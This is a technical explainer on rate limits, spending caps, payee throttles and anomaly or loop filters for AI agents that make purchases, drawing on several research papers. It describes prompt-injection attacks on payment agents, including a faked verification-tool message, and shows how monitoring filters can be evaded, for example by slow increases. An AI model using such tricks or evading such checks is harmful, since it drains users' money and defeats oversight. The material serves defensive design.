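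Agents in 2025 were often slower. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes a case in which the agent Agent S2 spent 50 steps and more than 40 minutes on the task of creating a user account with restricted access, or at least 48 seconds per step. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the figures don't measure how much agents have sped up, but they suggest that a limit based on one agent's speed may not suit the next.

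Most of that time went to the model's deliberation. For Agent S2, planning and checking took between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on the application, while screenshots and clicks together took about 3%. Late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to process a growing history of earlier steps. A stuck agent of this kind would therefore probably press the button more and more slowly.

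Speeding up the harness, the software around the model, doesn't necessarily speed up orders, but it may cause more mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues note that a typical harness takes two to three seconds from sending an action to receiving the next screenshot. They built one that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, but the next screenshot didn't show it. The window appeared in another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between. The delay in a typical harness gives programs time to respond. On a checkout page, the faster harness would make a premature second click more likely.

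### Is "faster than a human" a useful test?

Blocking anything that happens faster than a person could do it is almost useless for a model that deliberates between clicks, because such an agent is usually slower than a person. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, a job they estimate would take a person under 30 seconds. Their estimate covers the whole task rather than a single click.

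Double-clicking gives a rough measure of how fast people can click. Windows by default treats two clicks within half a second as a double-click, and most people manage this easily, so a test for superhuman speed would have to allow clicks at least that close together. An agent that presses "Place order" every eight seconds, or every 47 seconds, would be far too slow to trigger such a test.

A model that writes a script deliberates only once, and the script then repeats the action as fast as the computer and network allow. Summer Yue's email agent described something like this when it wrote about looping until all the old mail was gone. Some harnesses also let a model send several actions in one response, so a single decision can produce a group of clicks.

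Nobody places ten separate orders in five seconds by hand, so a threshold at that level would catch a runaway script and almost never block a person. But a script that waits a minute between orders would not trigger it. A speed test can therefore serve as an extra alarm, but the main limit on purchases has to depend on how often the user wants to buy things.

The gate also has to be in the right place to count what a script does. If a script contains a loop that sends 100 payments, a gate in the harness may count only the one tool call that runs the script. Aravind acknowledges a general form of this problem, that protection weakens when an agent can act outside the path the gate controls. One solution is to keep the card details in separate software that sends and counts every payment, so that the script cannot bypass the counter.

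### The virus throttle, a precedent for new payees

The limits described so far treat every purchase alike. *Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 computer security paper by Williamson of Hewlett-Packard Labs, proposed limiting only a computer's connections to new machines. Williamson observed that an infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas a healthy one makes new contacts more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently.

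Twycross and Williamson (2003) turned the idea into working software in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. The throttle keeps a list, called the working set, of up to five recently contacted machines. A connection to a machine on the list goes through immediately. So does a connection to a new machine if the list has room, and the throttle adds that machine to the list. If the list is full, a connection to a new machine joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue and replaces the oldest entry on the list with that connection's destination. If the queue is empty and the list is full at that point, the throttle drops the oldest entry to make room for one new contact.

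The throttle delays connections instead of refusing them, so a legitimate program delayed by mistake has only a short wait. Delayed connections wait in a queue, which a fast virus fills quickly. When the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle stops all further connection attempts. In tests, it stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after a single connection had got out.

The throttle was much less effective against slow viruses. In a March 2003 article in Virus Bulletin, Williamson and three colleagues tested it on an artificial worm that tried two new machines a second. The throttle took 106 seconds to stop the worm, which made 104 connections first. A worm that stayed below one new machine a second would pass without delay. The researchers accepted this and relied on other defences for slow threats.

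The throttle had little effect on normal use. In a trial reported in the same article, three people used throttled computers for two months. About 98% of their connections went through without delay, and most of the others waited one second. The longest delay was five seconds, which happened once in more than 80,000 connections. According to the article, the users didn't notice. Three people is a small sample, though. The throttle would also have delayed some legitimate programs more, such as web crawlers, which visit many sites in quick succession, much as an infected machine does.

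A gate for payments could apply the same rule to new payees. Payments to a familiar shop or regular contact would go through at once, while payments to new payees would wait in a queue. This could help if misleading text causes an agent to send money to several strangers, because most of the payments would still be in the queue when the user noticed the first one.

One connection a second is far too fast for payments. The Virus Bulletin article suggests better starting settings in its advice on email, with a list of about 20 recent addresses and one new address allowed every ten minutes. If an agent had to buy twelve gifts from twelve unfamiliar shops and its list had room for only one more address, the first order would go through immediately and the twelfth between 100 and 110 minutes later. An extra second rarely matters when a web page is loading, but after more than an hour and a half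 a sale may have ended or the cart may have expired.

A throttle on new payees would not stop duplicate charges. The second pair of headphones comes from the same shop as the first, so the shop is no longer a new payee and the order goes through. The second $200 payment to Alex in the coworker task would go through for the same reason. The agent therefore needs a limit on purchases as well as the throttle.

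Copying the original design too closely could even create duplicate orders. When Twycross and Williamson's software releases a connection, it also releases any others in the queue for the same destination, which is harmless because computers routinely retry network connections. But suppose an agent orders headphones from a new shop, gets no reply because the order is waiting in the queue, and orders again. When the gate reached that shop in the queue, it would release both orders together. To avoid this, it would have to notify the agent that the first order is waiting, and recognise the second as a retry by its idempotency key.

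## What to count: purchases, money and several agents together

The effect of a limit of two purchases an hour depends on what the gate counts as a purchase. Suppose an agent that should buy one pair of $40 headphones clicks four times on the checkout page:

1. The first click misses the "Place order" button.
2. The second click sends an order, but the network loses it.
3. The third click creates an order, but the confirmation gets lost.
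4. The fourth click creates another order.

The agent has made four clicks and three attempts, and the shop has accepted two payments. Both payments may still be unsettled, because card payments often take a day or more to reach the shop.

| What the gate counts | Count after four clicks | Pairs bought under a limit of two | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 4 | 0 | Blocks purchases because of clicks that did nothing |
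| Attempts | 3 | 1 | Counts lost orders and harmless retries as purchases |
| Accepted payments | 2 | 2 | Misses payments whose confirmation got lost |
| Settled payments | 0 | 2, and more if the agent keeps clicking | Allows more orders while earlier payments are pending |

Accepted payments are closest to what the user cares about, but a gate in the harness can count them only from confirmations. In this example, the gate has received only one confirmation for two orders, so it would allow a third pair.

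The gate can also count money. A count quota limits the number of successful payments, while an amount cap limits the agent's total spending. Unlike a quota, a $20 cap would have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg order, and a suitable cap would also stop the order for 100 mugs. But a $100 cap alone allows twenty unwanted $5 orders. An operator who uses both can limit the number of mistakes and their total cost.

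### Setting money aside before paying

An amount cap can fail when an agent sends several payments at once. Suppose the cap is $100 a day and the agent has already spent $60. It then sends two $40 orders to different shops at the same moment. The gate checks each order against the $60, gets a total of exactly $100, and lets both through. The user pays $140.

Checking and updating the total in one step doesn't help if the gate adds a payment to the total only after the shop confirms it. The gate has to reserve the money first:

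1. It adds up the money already spent, the money reserved for pending payments and the new amount. If the sum is over the cap, it refuses the payment.
2. Otherwise it reserves the new amount, in the same step as the check, and then sends the payment.
3. If the payment succeeds, the gate moves the amount from "reserved" to "spent".
4. If the payment has definitely failed, the gate releases the money.

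With this method, the gate reserves the last of the day's money for the first $40 order and refuses the second. The same method works for a count quota, except that the gate reserves one purchase instead of a sum.

After a timeout, the gate should keep the reservation until it confirms the order's outcome. This can block legitimate purchases. If the network lost the first $40 order, the user can't spend that money on anything else until the gate confirms the loss. Releasing the reservation after a fixed time is risky for the same reason as reordering after a fixed time. A retry with the same idempotency key can use the existing reservation.

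The reserved amount also has to cover the final bill. Operator bought eggs priced at $13.19, but the bill came to $31.43, so a gate that had reserved only the price of the eggs would have been $18.24 short.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that handles competing requests one at a time. It reserves the money, makes the transfer, and then records the payment and updates its counters together. If the transfer fails, the gate restores the earlier state. This is easiest when one system controls both the money and the counters, as in the cryptocurrency wallet software tested in the paper. A shop and a bank run separate systems, so an ordinary card purchase can leave the gate with money reserved and no confirmation of whether the payment went through.

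### Why a quota can beat an amount cap

When payments differ in size, an amount cap may allow more wrong payments than a quota. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a finance agent that must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units of money. Before leaving the agent alone, the payer approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payout, and allows at most one correction, meaning a payout sent to its alternative recipient. This gives five approved plans, one with no corrections and four with one correction.

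The business later decides to correct the 12-unit payout. But an attacker controls the agent, and the payouts are due before the gate can verify which plan the business chose. The attacker can't change amounts or invent recipients, but can mix payments from different plans.

An amount cap on corrections has to be at least 12 units, or the gate would block the correction the business wants. Under a 12-unit cap, the attacker can send the 12 units to the original recipient, who should no longer get them, and send all three 4-unit payouts to their alternative recipients. Those three corrections total 12 units, so the gate allows them and all 24 units go to the wrong people.

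With a quota of one correction, the attacker can misdirect only one of the small payouts. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the original recipient, so the worst case is 16 units.

No gate with the same information can guarantee that fewer than 16 units go to the wrong recipients. The payer approved a plan that corrects only the second payout, so the gate has to allow that plan. If the business actually chose to correct the first payout, the plan sends 12 units to an outdated recipient and 4 to an alternative who should get nothing. The gate receives the same requests either way, so it can't block the plan only when it is wrong.

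This result assumes that nobody can verify the chosen plan in time and that every approved plan must be able to finish without further approval. If the payer can confirm the plan before any money is due, the gate can prevent every wrong payment. If only the 12-unit payout can wait for confirmation, the worst case falls to 8 units under either limit. Delaying the largest payment can therefore help more than switching from a cap to a quota.

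When the payer allows *q* corrections and each correction keeps the amount the same, the worst cases are:

- **With a count quota:** the *q* largest payouts plus the next *q* largest.
- **With an amount cap:** the *q* largest payouts plus the largest total of other payouts that fits under the cap.

The cap has to equal the sum of the *q* largest payouts, so that the payer can correct all of them. In the example, the quota gives 12 + 4 = 16 and the cap gives 12 + 12 = 24.

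The two limits have the same worst case if the payer allows no corrections, if all payouts are equal, or if the payer allows corrections to at least half of them. They can also match by chance. With payouts of 12, 10, 4 and 4 and one permitted correction, the worst case is 22 under either limit, because the attacker can't fit more than 10 of the remaining units under the cap. If an agent buys identical $40 headphones or pays every coworker $200, the amounts are equal, so the choice between a quota and a cap makes no difference to this risk.

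Zheng and colleagues prove that, for *n* payouts, a quota can reduce the worst case by at most a fraction (*n* − 2*q*) / (2(*n* − *q*)), provided that *n* is greater than 2*q* and *q* is at least 1. For four payouts and one correction, this maximum is one third, which the example reaches with its reduction from 24 to 16.

The gains on test data were smaller. Zheng and colleagues took 356,613 payment amounts from an IBM simulator and 1,980 from a set of test scenarios, then invented recipients and corrections. In batches of 16 to 64 payouts, with corrections allowed for up to a quarter of the payouts, a quota cut the total worst-case loss by about 16% to 17% on the IBM amounts and 10% to 13% on the scenario amounts. When they allowed only one correction in a batch of 64, the reductions were 1.3% and 0.6%. In tests that kept the original payment scenarios intact, the reduction was 2.7%.

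These calculations assume the worst case, so they don't measure how often such attacks happen. Zheng and colleagues also widened the range of settings after their earlier tests found small gains. A quota is probably worth using when an agent pays many different amounts, but nobody should expect it to cut losses by a third.

### Does lower spending mean less harm?

A spending cap can lower an agent's spending by blocking purchases that the user wanted. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a server that sells data for $10 a request. An agent asks for the data, is asked to pay, pays, and gets a token that it exchanges for the data. The payments were simulated and modelled on UPI, India's instant payment system. The server's policy capped spending at $10 per request and $100 per day.

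A script ran six scenarios with and without the policy. Total spending fell from $550 to $400, or by 27.3%, and the reported success rate under the policy was 52.8%. The results for each scenario make these figures less impressive:

| Scenario | Spending without the policy | Spending with the policy | Success rate with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
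| Reuse of an old token | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid token | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Token used after a short delay | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Repeated payment with the same idempotency key | $50 | $50 | 100% |

Of the $150 saved, $100 came from blocking requests in the scenario labelled as normal use. The other $50 came from the overspending scenario, which seems to have used the same $10 requests but had fewer of them, 15 per trial compared with 20 for normal use. The cap blocked every request after the tenth, whether or not the experimenters had labelled the scenario as a problem.

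The 52.8% that Uddin and colleagues describe as the success rate for legitimate requests is the plain average of all six rates in the table, including the rates for two attacks that were supposed to fail. Without those two, the average is 79.2%. For normal use alone, it is 50%.

Lower spending therefore doesn't show that the policy prevented harm, because a gate that refused every payment would cut spending by 100%. To measure prevented harm, the experimenters would have to decide in advance which purchases the user wanted, then count how many unwanted ones the gate stopped and how many wanted ones it blocked. The test does show that the cap held, since spending never exceeded $100 in any scenario. It also shows that the cap didn't help prevent duplicate charges. The idempotency keys handled those, and spending in that scenario was the same with and without the policy.

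The daily total in APEX includes settled payments, whether or not the agent has used its token to collect the data, but not payments in progress. Suppose the limit is $100 and $90 has settled. If two $10 requests arrive together, both can pass the check and bring the total to $110, unless the server checks and records each payment in a single step. The risk is brief in APEX because a payment settles in a local database within a fraction of a second. A real payment provider could take much longer, and the server would need to reserve the money.

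### Checking who gets the money

An agent can also pay the wrong person while staying within its spending limit. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a gate that checks the recipient as well as the amount. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people wrote 4,371 attacks meant to trick a payment agent in a simulated bank. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the gate, replayed the attacks on 14 AI models with and without it.

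Each attack belonged to one of five policy levels. The last column covers tests without the gate and gives the share in which the agent requested a payment.

| Level | Largest payment | Permitted recipients | Further conditions | Tests with a payment request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | None | 10.9% |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three approved recipients | None | 3.0% |
| 3 | $500 | One approved recipient | Daily cap | 0.1% |
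| 4 | $1,000 | One approved recipient | Caps, idempotency and an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | None | Nobody | No payments allowed | 25.3% |

The attacks and instructions differed at each level, so the rates don't show which policy is safest. At level 4, the agent had instructions to process documented payments to the approved recipient, and nearly all of its requests named that recipient. A benchmark that counted every request as a failure would have made this level look very unsafe.

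At levels 2 to 4, the agent paid an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 tests without the gate and in none of 69,297 tests with it. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 of the tests with the gate, so it wasn't blocking all of them. Many attacks came from the same contest session, and Uchibeke estimates that up to 0.38% of sessions could still produce a failure.

In 112 of the 140 wrong payments, the attacker faked a message from the bank's verification tool to make it appear that the tool had already approved the recipient. The fake message didn't affect the gate, because the gate checked the recipient against its own list and didn't use the conversation.

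These results are good evidence for lists of approved recipients but provide little evidence about quotas or amount caps. The gate refused 187 payment requests at levels 2 to 4, of which 148 named a forbidden recipient and only 13 exceeded a limit. Uchibeke also included no ordinary errands, so the tests don't measure how often the gate would block a legitimate payment. A duplicate payment to Alex in the coworker task would pass a recipient check, because Alex was supposed to be paid once.

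The Level 5 results are a reason to count attempts as well as payments. With the gate in place, agents requested payments in 4,960 tests and made 9,385 requests in total, so they often tried again after a refusal. No payment succeeded, so the count toward a payment quota would have stayed at zero, but a separate limit on attempts could have alerted the operator that an agent was stuck.

### Ten agents with a limit of two

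A limit also has a scope, which is the group of purchases that share one counter. Ten agents that each keep to a limit of two orders an hour can still place twenty orders in an hour between them, and at $40 an order the user would pay $800. This could happen if one agent starts several helpers, or if the harness gives every new session its own counter.

A limit per payee works well in the coworker task. With a quota of one payment per person, the agent could pay all eight coworkers, but the gate would block the second payment to Alex. The same quota for shops would stop the agent from ordering a second pair of headphones from the original shop, but not from ordering them from another shop after getting no confirmation from the first. It would also block a legitimate second order, such as milk that the user forgot to include in a grocery order.

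A per-user limit covers all of a person's agents, at every shop they use. With a shared limit of five orders an hour, the ten agents could spend at most $200 on headphones. But one faulty agent could use up the allowance and leave the other nine unable to buy anything. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their quota, which an attacker can use up before an honest request arrives.

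A limit for a whole organisation has to be high enough to cover everyone's normal purchases. If a company allows 200 orders an hour, a single stuck agent could place all 200. The company also needs smaller limits for each user or agent, and the gate should allow a purchase only if it fits within every limit.

Agents can share a limit only if they share a record of what they have spent and reserved. Splitting the limit in advance removes the need for a shared record but leaves much of the money unused. If ten agents split a $100 limit equally, each gets $10 and none can buy $40 headphones. With a shared record, any two of them could each buy a pair.

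The record also has to carry over when the agents' payment credentials, the digital proofs that they may spend the user's money, change. Zheng and colleagues require all credentials for the same batch of payments to draw on the same allowance, even if the payer issues new ones, so that an agent can't get a new allowance by renewing its credentials.

Two agents that share a limit may still each buy headphones when the user wanted only one pair. To prevent this, they also need to share an idempotency key for the purchase, or a record that one of them has already taken it on.

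### Limits in payment protocols and cards

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents, lets users put limits in a mandate. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes open mandates, which set conditions for a future purchase, from closed mandates, which authorise a specific one. An open mandate can include:

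- the products and their exact quantities
- the permitted shops
- a minimum and maximum for each payment
- a total budget for repeated payments
- how often payments may recur, and how many there may be

A user could sign an open mandate for one pair of the headphones from a particular shop at no more than $40. If the agent put two pairs in the cart, the shop would have to reject the order because the quantity didn't match.

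The options for recurring payments are on demand, daily, weekly, every two weeks, monthly, quarterly and annually. There is no hourly option, so this setting can't express a limit such as three purchases an hour. A maximum number of on-demand payments works as a count quota.

AP2 counts recurring payments by how many times the agent has presented the mandate, so a payment that later fails may still count toward the quota. A payment passes if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", so a developer who takes "current occurrences" to mean only earlier payments will allow thirteen payments on a mandate for twelve.

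AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prevents duplicate purchases by forbidding an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection receipt for the previous one. As with any ban on retries, the user may not get the item if the order is lost. The rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere describes as a potential attacker, so the harness should enforce it in ordinary software that the model can't override.

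The shop checks the products, while the payment credential provider and the card network, if one is involved, check the payment limits. To enforce a budget, they must track earlier payments, which some software doesn't yet do. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, the documentation for one commercial gate, lists enforcing budgets and recurrence limits across payments as future work; for now, the gate only records them.

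A budget also covers only payments made under its mandate. If a user signs separate $100 mandates for ten agents, the agents can spend $1,000 in total. The current AP2 specification doesn't cover how one agent delegates a mandate to another, so a developer whose agent uses helpers has to design the shared limit separately.

Payment cards offer simpler limits that work on ordinary websites. Many card issuers let customers create a virtual card, a separate card number with its own spending limit. Some virtual cards work only at one shop or for a single payment, and some business card services limit the number of payments in a day or month. If a user gave the agent a single-use card with a $45 limit, the agent could buy one pair of headphones and the issuer would decline a second charge. This works even if the shop doesn't use idempotency keys or the agent bypasses the harness. But the issuer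 might decline part of a legitimate order if the shop charged for two shipments separately.

Card issuers already use a form of reservation. When an issuer approves a purchase, it usually places a hold on the money until the payment settles. The final amount can still differ, for example when a restaurant adds a tip.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also restrict repeated attempts, mainly by limiting how often a merchant may retry a card after the issuer has declined it. These rules don't protect a user whose agent orders the same headphones five times if every payment is approved.

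## Anomaly filters: unusual activity and repetition without progress

Whoever sets a quota or cap has to pick a number in advance, and a number that suits a family's grocery agent will be far too low for a company's purchasing agent. An anomaly filter can instead compare an agent's recent activity with what its own record shows is normal. Another kind of filter detects actions that the agent keeps repeating without making progress, regardless of how active it normally is.

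### Comparing a day's purchases with the baseline

The simplest baseline consists of an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far days typically fall from the average. The filter turns each new day into a z-score:

z = (today's purchases − average) / standard deviation

Suppose an agent averages 4 purchases a day with a standard deviation of 2, and a filter flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average, meaning more than 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 purchases. If purchases happen independently of one another, this agent would exceed 10 by chance about once a year. Real purchases come in clumps, so false alarms would probably be more common.

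An agent stuck on the headphones page, clicking every 47 seconds, would reach its eleventh order just under eight minutes after the first. By then it would have placed ten orders totaling $400. A single duplicate charge would raise an ordinary day from 4 purchases to 5, a z-score of only 0.5.

A filter that measures the time between identical orders is better suited to catching a single duplicate.

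A filter can also combine several measures. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes one for groups of cooperating agents. It calculates z-scores for about 15 measures, such as cost and response time, and groups them into five scores. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how unusual a combination is, given how the scores normally move together. For just two measures with z-scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*, the squared distance is

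*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose the agent's daily orders and the number of different products it buys each day both average 4, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9. On a day with seven orders for seven products, both z-scores are 1.5 and *D*² is about 2.4. On a day with seven orders for the same headphones, the z-scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so neither measure would trigger an alarm by itself, but *D*² is 45. With a threshold of roughly 9.2, which about 1% of normal days would exceed, the filter would flag only the second day.

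Shukla tested the method on artificial logs of software, data-quality and lending work, with faults added. When agents drifted from their goals, the method took 5.6 seconds on average to flag the problem and wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal activity, compared with 12.3 seconds and 4.5% for fixed thresholds. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Shukla elsewhere reports that the method was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across all types of fault, but the difference for goal drift alone is 6.7 seconds. Shukla also used two weeks of logs from an office assistant, but none of the tests involved purchases.

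### A baseline that moves with the agent

An agent's habits change, so the filter has to update its baseline. Shukla uses an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives more weight to recent values. For daily purchases, the formula would be

new average = *λ* × today's purchases + (1 − *λ*) × old average

With Shukla's default of *λ* = 0.25, today makes up 25% of the average, yesterday about 19% and the day before about 14%.

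Shukla's rule compares today's value with an average that already includes today, which makes the filter more lenient. If the agent with an average of 4 makes 12 purchases, the new average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6. Even if the standard deviation stays at 2, 12 is exactly three standard deviations above the new average, so the filter doesn't flag it. Including today therefore raises the effective limit from 10 purchases to 12. Comparing today's value with yesterday's average would bring the limit back to 10.

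Including today in the baseline causes a worse problem when the baseline is only a few days long, because one extreme day raises both the average and the standard deviation. In a window of ten days or fewer, no day can have a z-score above 3, whether the agent makes 20 purchases or 2,000. Shukla's default window of 80 entries avoids this, but filling it with daily purchase counts would take almost three months.

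### New agents, fixed habits, holidays and slow increases

Some situations are difficult for any filter of this kind. The figures below are calculated from the formulas because Shukla's experiments don't cover these cases. The figures for the holiday and the slow increase assume that the standard deviation stays at 2 and that the filter compares each day with the previous day's average.

A new agent has no past activity from which to calculate an average or standard deviation. The operator can borrow a baseline from similar users or rely on a fixed limit until there is enough data. Shukla recommends setting up the filter during a "quiet period" of normal operation. This only works if the agent behaves well then. If a slow checkout page makes the agent order everything twice in its first month, the filter will treat double orders as normal.

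If an agent has always bought exactly one item a day, the standard deviation of its daily purchases is zero. The z-score formula then divides by zero, and badly written software may crash or skip the check. If the rule instead flags any difference from the mean greater than three times the standard deviation, it will flag the first day with two purchases. That would catch a duplicate charge, but it would also flag the first day when the user wanted two things.

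Including today in the window avoids the division by zero, but after 79 days with one purchase each, a day with two purchases gets the same z-score as a day with 200, just under 9. An operator could instead set a minimum standard deviation, but with a minimum of 1, the filter would allow four purchases a day and miss the duplicate.

During a holiday peak, the agent might buy 12 gifts a day for two weeks. The filter raises one false alarm, on the first day, because 12 is 8 above the average. By the second day the average has risen to 6, and another 12 purchases no longer exceed the limit. By the end of the peak the limit is close to 18, so on the first ordinary day afterwards a faulty agent could add 13 unwanted orders to the usual four without triggering the filter. A baseline from the previous December would help, but it takes a year to collect.

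A slow increase may never trigger the filter. If purchases rise by one a day, the average rises too and settles about four purchases behind. This gap never exceeds the threshold of six, so the filter flags nothing. After 30 days the agent is making 34 purchases a day, which would cost $1,360 at $40 each. The gap settles at the daily increase divided by *λ*, so any steady rise of up to 1.5 purchases a day would go unflagged. A growing business might want such an increase, but for other users a fixed quota or amount cap is a useful addition because it doesn't rise with the agent's activity.

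### Recognising a loop

A filter can detect loops without information about the user's habits, but it needs a definition of a repeat. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that the agent has made before with the same details and the same result. The two calls don't have to be consecutive. A repeated call that returns something new isn't a loop, because the agent may have learned something from it.

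The tests used CodeGym, a set of puzzles that require many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small model, looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the harness condensed the history to save space. In a separate test, deleting the record of the agent's latest call raised the chance that its next action repeated that call from 3.3% to 48.8%. This suggests that an agent could also pay twice if the harness drops the record of a payment from the agent's working memory, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

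Chen and colleagues used the loops to train the model, pairing each looping action with the next different action the agent took and teaching the model to prefer the later action. After training, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of tasks and used 4.7 steps per task instead of 15. Its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, while that of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

They also tested a blocker that worked more like a gate, refusing repeated calls and returning the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. That is a poor result for a method meant to change the agent's behaviour, but a payment gate only has to stop the repeated call from taking effect.

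This definition of a loop fits payments poorly. A successful duplicate purchase usually returns a new order number, so buying a second pair of headphones by mistake wouldn't count as a loop. The filter also needs the result of the second call, which arrives only after the payment, so a gate that acts before payment has to evaluate the call without it.

Repetition is harder to detect in screen agents, because the filter has to determine whether two screenshots or two clicks are the same. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called VLAA-GUI that keeps two counters. One counts repeats of the same action with no visible change on the screen and triggers at two. The other triggers when the last three screens look alike. A separate model reviews recent steps for longer patterns.

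Han and colleagues tested VLAA-GUI on 361 Linux desktop tasks and 154 Windows tasks, and removed the loop-breaking component to measure its effect. Its benefit depended on the model and the number of steps allowed:

| Model and tasks | Step limit | Success without loop breaker | Success with loop breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Linux | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Linux | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% |
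| Gemini 3 Flash, Linux | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Windows | 50 | 52.6% | 60.4% |

The component also reduced the share of steps that Gemini 3 Flash wasted in loops on the Linux tasks, from 4.9% to 2.8%.

A stuck agent may click a few pixels to the left of its previous click, which an exact comparison would treat as a new action. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) therefore counts nearby clicks as the same. Its filter raises an alarm when at least two of the agent's last five actions were the same kind of click as the one it now proposes, within 80 coordinate units of it. The filter also looks for short cycles, such as alternating between two buttons. Since repetition can be legitimate, the agent's model then has to confirm that the agent is stuck. If it does, it generates four possible next actions, and the harness removes those that match the loop.

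They tested this on the same 361 Linux tasks with small models that can run on local hardware. Qwen3-VL-8B, which used only the loop recovery, improved from 32.8% to 34.8%. OpenCUA-7B gained 3.8 percentage points, but from a separate check on whether the task was finished.

There is little evidence that grouping nearby clicks caused the improvement. When Lee and Choi required the coordinates to match exactly, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 36.9% of tasks, slightly more than with the 80-unit tolerance. The exact-match setting had only three trials, so the difference may be due to chance.

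Raising the alarm at the second repeat instead of the third reduced success to 33.0%, almost the same as with no loop recovery. Lee and Choi suggest that the stricter setting interrupted useful repetition. For a payment, however, an alarm at the third press comes too late, because the second may already have charged the buyer twice. A harness probably needs a separate, stricter rule for the "Place order" button.

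### How a loop breaker could place another order

These methods are all meant to help the agent finish its task. None of the three papers reports how often an agent paid twice, so the danger described here is an inference from how the methods work.

Suppose the headphones order has gone through, but the page still shows "Place order". The agent clicks the button twice and nothing visible changes. VLAA-GUI's first counter reaches two, and the harness forces the agent to try another method. Han and colleagues' example is moving from a keyboard shortcut to a menu click and then to a command line. On a checkout page, the agent might press Enter or submit the form with a script, and either could place a third order.

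CANDID could have the same effect. It removes proposed clicks near the blocked button but allows other kinds of action, including pressing Enter. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while it is recovering from a loop. That makes sense for agents that often give up too early, but here the order has already succeeded and the agent should stop.

VLAA-GUI has a separate check that requires visible evidence before the agent can finish. If the confirmation page never loaded, this check might lead the agent to look in the order history, which would help, or to place the order again.

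The counters could still be useful for payments if the harness treated a click, the Enter key and a script as attempts at the same payment, and did a read-back before allowing any of them. A written warning to the agent would be weaker. When Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B warnings modelled on VLAA-GUI's, it repeated the exact same action 61.5% of the time.

### When the status keeps changing

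A loop filter can also miss a looping agent that receives slightly different information each time. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that checked the status of a background job during a simulated office task. When the status was settled, the agent made a median of five tool calls. When the status kept changing, it made a median of 40, including 36 status checks, and stopped only because it reached its 40-turn limit. Each condition had three runs with one model, Qwen3.8-27B. In a similar test with a limit of 200 turns, the same model made 200 calls.

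The counters behind the status changed every three or four seconds, so many of the answers probably contained new numbers. DeLoop's definition wouldn't count those checks as loops. The agent also made 40 calls while the status stayed at "pending", and if those answers were identical, the definition would have counted every check after the first. The agent behaved much the same way in both cases, but a filter based on the definition might have flagged only the second.

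Repeated checking is sometimes justified. In another version of the test, the updates stopped after ten changes, and the agent finished normally after a median of 37 calls. A filter that ended every long series of checks would have interrupted the agent.

A shopping agent could face a similar situation on an order page that shows a changing queue position or delivery estimate. Refreshing that page usually costs nothing, but some services charge for each request. The simulated data server in APEX charges $10 per request, so 36 checks at that price would cost $360.

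A better sign of progress would be a change in something the user asked for, such as an order moving from "processing" to "confirmed". A queue position that moves from 14 to 13 wouldn't count. This check is harder to program than comparing two screens, because the harness has to distinguish the changes that matter. A fixed limit on total calls is simpler, and it stopped the agent in Yu and colleagues' tests.

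### What the order of actions reveals

Counting payments doesn't capture the steps before and after them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and flags departures from it. The filter uses logs from a gateway, software that passes messages between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

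The filter first uses past runs to sort the tools into ordered levels. One test agent, at a clinic, analysed a patient's symptoms and then recommended departments. It could recommend orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so those two tools were on the same level. Recommending a department before analysing the symptoms would break the order.

If the steps are in a normal order, the filter checks their content against rules that a language model has summarised from past runs. For example, sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows the usual steps but doesn't match the symptoms.

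The second test agent did work closer to shopping, submitting purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the filter caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs, compared with 77.7% and 75.7% for DeepSeek-V3 on its own. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the filter caught only 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs.

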